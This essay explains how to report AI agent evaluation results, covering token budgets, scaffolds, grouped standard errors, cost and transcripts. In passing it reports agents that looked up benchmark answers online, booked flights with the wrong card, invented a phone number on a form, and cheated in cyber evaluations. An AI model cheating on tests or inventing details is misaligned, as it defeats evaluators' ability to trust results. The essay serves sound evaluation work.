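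The same uncertainty looks smaller when the forecast is a date. A horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours. Models would reach it in about 7 months on the fastest trend and 14 on the slowest. If the starting level could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the range widens to between 5 and 19 months. For many decisions, such as when to have a new security measure in place, a range of dates is more useful than a horizon in hours. This forecast applies to well-specified software tasks that a computer can mark, at a 50% success rate, with budgets like METR's.

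## Report the score so that others can use it

Forecasters can allow for differences in budget, scaffold and tasks only if evaluators report them. Verma argues that a result is "best read as a sentence, not a scalar", and AISI's cyber time horizons are a good example. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's own set-up, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its test suite.

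That sentence names the token cap, the success rate and the kind of task. It leaves out the margin of error, the cost and whether more tokens would have helped. An evaluator can supply all of this in six steps:

1. Write down the claim that the score is meant to support, before running the test.
2. List the protocol in full.
3. Give the score at several budgets, and say whether it was still rising at the largest.
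4. Give an interval that covers both the choice of tasks and luck between runs.
5. Give the cost next to the score.
6. Publish the transcripts, which are the full logs of the runs, where that is safe.

The headline result then fits a template:

> [Model, checkpoint and reasoning setting], run in [scaffold] with [budget] per task, succeeded on [rate and interval] of [number] tasks from [benchmark and version]. The tasks cover [kinds of work] but not [kinds of work]. At the largest budget, the score [was still rising / had levelled off], and each success cost [amount].

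The first step prevents arguments about what a result meant. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into a form computers can run, at a cost of about $20,000. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional standards. Both were right, because the experiment was good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that the compiler was fit for use.

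### What a full protocol looks like

The protocol fits in a short table. This one describes the Terminal-Bench runs by McFadyen and colleagues:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Six named models at a high reasoning setting, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call |
| Scaffold | A ReAct-style loop with a command line and Python, which summarises older history after 130,000 tokens |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per run, counting input, output and reasoning |
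| Submissions | Up to 999, ending after three equivalent answers in a row |
| Feedback | Right or wrong in half of the runs, none in the other half |
| Tasks | 86 from version 2.0, with ten runs per task and model |
| Grader | The benchmark's own tests |
| How runs with feedback ended | 65.8% correct, 21.0% repeated answers, 13.2% out of tokens |

The last row is easy to leave out, but it shows whether a larger budget might have helped. A complete record would also include the provider, the hardware limits and the version details covered earlier.

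A curve takes little extra work to report, because it comes from the same long runs. AISI also reports how many tasks a model can solve at each budget and how reliably it solves them. This helps readers tell whether the model is weak or the test stopped too early.

### Intervals for related tasks

The usual standard error treats all tasks as independent. Tasks that share a document or a piece of software often succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than their number suggests. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for pairs of tasks in the same group:

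SE²(grouped) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of tasks, sᵢ is the score on task i and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks within a group.

Suppose a benchmark has 12 tasks in four groups of three, and an agent passes every task in two groups and fails every task in the other two. The average is 0.5, so the usual squared standard error is 0.25/12, or 0.0208. The correction for grouping adds a term for pairs of tasks in the same group. Each group has six ordered pairs, and each pair contributes 0.25, so the total is 4 × 6 × 0.25 = 6 and the added term is 6/144, or 0.0417. The grouped standard error is therefore √0.0625, or 25 points, compared with 14.4 without the correction. The 12 tasks give only as much information as four independent ones, so the 95% interval widens from 22–78% to 1–99%.

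Grouping related questions raises the standard error much more on some benchmarks than on others, so an evaluator has to calculate the effect for each one. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. In Miller's data, grouping the translations of each problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, has 84 tasks built on 11 shared game files, and grouping the tasks by file raised the standard errors by only 6% on average.

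Repeated runs of one task also form a group. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, reports a correlation of 0.48 between runs of the same task. With r runs per task, this correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + 0.48(r − 1). If an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each, its 500 runs give about as much information as 171 independent ones. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is then 3.8 points, compared with 2.2 if all 500 runs were independent.

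*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that redrawing only the runs greatly understates the uncertainty. It recommends a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random and then the runs within each task. AISI does this 1,000 times for its time horizons.

Miller suggests reporting the number of tasks, the number of groups and the standard error with every score. A comparison of two models also needs the standard error of the difference. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the two models' results correlate at 0.5 across tasks, the difference has a standard error of √(9 + 9 − 2 × 0.5 × 9), or 3 points. A reader with only the overall scores would have to assume no correlation and use 4.2 points. Publishing the result for each task lets readers calculate the correlation and use it instead.

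### Transcripts and costs

A pass rate can hide problems that are obvious in the transcripts. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tool use. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the logs and found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the tasks, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

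Transcripts need to be complete to be useful. Dong and colleagues had the reasoning, actions and screenshots from the failed runs they re-examined, but still couldn't decide whether 5 of the 150 verdicts were right.

Publishing full transcripts isn't always safe. A transcript of a cyber test may contain a working exploit, and transcripts of any test can put its answers into the training data of later models. In such cases an evaluator can publish counts of how the runs ended and show the full transcripts only to trusted reviewers.

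The leaderboard also records the tokens and dollars spent on every run and plots accuracy against cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much, which a table of accuracy alone would not show.

### Rewriting a headline

The claim that "AI can do expert cyber work" can be rewritten with AISI's results from spring 2026, which later models have since beaten.

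1. Name the model. "AI" becomes "the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview".
2. Name the task. "Expert cyber work" becomes "The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network", which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours.
3. Replace "can do" with a count. The model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.
4. Add the budget, which was up to 100 million tokens per attempt.
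5. State what made the task easier than real work. The network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it.
6. Add the uncertainty. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%.

The result is:

> The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (95% interval 26% to 88%), using AISI's set-up and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. The target is a small, undefended company network to which the model already had access.

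The interval covers only random variation between runs, because all the runs used the same network. It doesn't show how well the model would do on other networks, even similar ones. The same checkpoint did worse on Cooling Tower, AISI's other network.

### When to write "at least"

If a model solves a task within a token cap, a higher cap can't undo that success. When the score is still rising at the cap, an evaluator can therefore write that the model solves "at least 40% of these tasks". McFadyen and colleagues call such scores "budget-censored lower bounds". The bound applies only to that model and those tasks, not to the rest of the domain. To allow for luck, the evaluator should put the lower end of the interval after "at least".

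The budget is a poor reason to add the words to the rewritten headline, because McFadyen and colleagues found that the average number of steps Mythos Preview completed on The Last Ones levelled off within 100 million tokens. A better scaffold might still have raised the success rate.

A high score isn't a lower bound on ability if some of the successes aren't real:

- A faulty grader may accept wrong answers. At the error rates Datacurve estimated for SWE-bench Pro, a model that really solves 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, so "at least 15%" would be false.
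- The answers may have leaked into the training data, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-6 Astra and ExploitBench.
- The scaffold may have done the work, as it did on ComtradeBench.
- The model may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The rule for counting answers matters too. If only the last answer counts, a longer run can lower the score, so a capped score isn't a lower bound.

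When a model fails every attempt, the evaluator should report the number of attempts and an upper limit on the success rate, because "at least 0%" is true of any model. For example, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 26%, and that limit applies only at the budget tested.

### Risk assessments and purchases need different tests

An evaluator who has written down the claim can choose a protocol to match it:

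| Choice | Assessing the risk of an attack | Choosing a model to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The best an attacker could plausibly use | The product that staff would use |
| Budget | Very high, plus a low one for attackers with little money | What the buyer would pay per task |
| Attempts | Many, if an attacker can see which one worked | Usually one |
| Feedback | What an attacker would get | What staff would get |
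| Main result | The highest success rate, and the cost per success | Reliability, and the total cost per task |

A buyer also needs to know what a failure costs. Suppose model A succeeds 70% of the time at $2 per attempt and model B succeeds 80% of the time at $10 (the numbers are invented). A is far cheaper per success, at $2.86 against $12.50. But if fixing each failure costs $200 in staff time, the average task costs $2 + 0.3 × $200 = $62 with A and $10 + 0.2 × $200 = $50 with B. B is cheaper overall when a failure costs more than $80.

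METR notes that gains in reliability can be more valuable near 100%. An improvement from 95% to 100% would let a buyer stop checking the output, whereas one from 40% to 45% would not. A risk assessor usually cares less about those last few points, since an attacker who can retry may need only one success.

### Tests with a single task

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose open-world evaluations for work that benchmarks can't capture. An evaluator gives an agent one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting, steps in when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, and studies the logs closely. Such a test can find abilities that a benchmark would miss because a CAPTCHA stopped the agent or because hundreds of runs would cost too much.

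In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because Apple's rules or a software crash made it unavoidable and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

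The logs showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. They also showed that building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total cost. Almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which a better scaffold could do far more cheaply. Someone who saw only the total would greatly overestimate the cost of flooding the store with such apps.

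Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators state what they are measuring, do a trial run, monitor the agent during the run, record every human intervention, release the logs and report the cost. They accept that these tests can't rank models or show how often an agent would succeed. One published app shows that the task is possible, which is useful as an early warning, but a forecaster can't put that result on a trend line.

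### How often published results meet these standards

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They were interested in construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. They make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability.
2. Measure only that ability, separately from skills such as formatting an answer.
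3. Choose representative tasks.
4. State the limits of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Explain why the benchmark is valid.

They illustrate the third with the AIME competition. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

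Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, 53.4% came with evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, though 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

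Reports of individual results have similar gaps, including the missing token limits that McFadyen and colleagues found. Verma cites a 2026 survey of 9,018 papers whose authors ran language models on their own machines. Only about 36% of the papers without published code named the inference engine, the software that runs the model. In the same survey, changing only the engine moved one model's score on a mathematics test by up to 16.6 points.

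Comparable agent results were also rare before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Only two of its nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of its models in the same scaffold. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked a clear definition, a record of interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and ability. No source gives the share of results that meet all of these standards, but it is probably very small.

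### Do full curves cost too much?

The strongest objection to all this is the price. Some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens per run, though others are affordable. AISI paid an average of $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs on each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. That is little for a government or a large developer, but a lot for a university group that wants to test 20 models. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 in total.

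Some benchmarks, such as HealthBench, don't need large budgets. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. It hasn't published any of these budgets yet, and they would need regular updates as models improve.

An evaluator can also stop testing once the estimate is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that updates the margin of error during the test and stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool requires more data, because a safety test may be meant to detect one rare success. Evaluators can first try the tool on finished results, or run it during a test without letting it stop anything and see what it would have saved.

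In AISI's tests, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the scores much. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, describes a design of 200 tasks with ten runs each. That is a generous number of repeats, and AISI says that leaner designs may save less. Cutting 97% of the 2,000 runs leaves 60, so at least 140 of the 200 tasks never ran. This is fine for an average score but a problem for comparing models task by task. The benchmarks AISI names, such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, consist of short tasks, so the savings on long agent runs are less certain. The tool reduces the number of runs, not their length, so it makes a high token cap more affordable but can't replace one.

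Using fewer tasks saves money too. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and cut the computing cost of HELM, a large collection of tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 with nearly the same ranking. But a similar ranking isn't enough to estimate a trend, as Zhu's price index showed.

The solution that needs the least compute would be to predict high-budget scores from low-budget runs. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists it as an open question, and it has published no figures on their accuracy. METR points to a 2024 study in which the share of problems solved at least once often rose predictably with the number of attempts, from one to about ten thousand. That supports extrapolating over repeated attempts when a computer can check the answers. Extrapolating to a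 single longer run is riskier. In AISI's cyber suite, about 8% of tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so runs with smaller budgets would have contained no successes on those tasks to extrapolate from.

Until such methods are tested, an evaluator can run a random sample of the tasks at the high budget. Suppose 25 of 100 tasks get one long run each, and five of those runs succeed only after the usual cap. The estimated gain is 20 points, with a standard error of 8. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the usual cap cuts off some runs that would have succeeded, and it takes only a quarter of the long runs needed to test every task.

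How much precision an evaluator needs depends on the decision. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model solves half of a set of tasks. If the lower end of the score's confidence interval is above 50% at a small budget, the evaluator doesn't need to test larger budgets. A score of 20% at the same budget doesn't show that the model is safe, so evaluators should spend their money for longer runs on cases like this.
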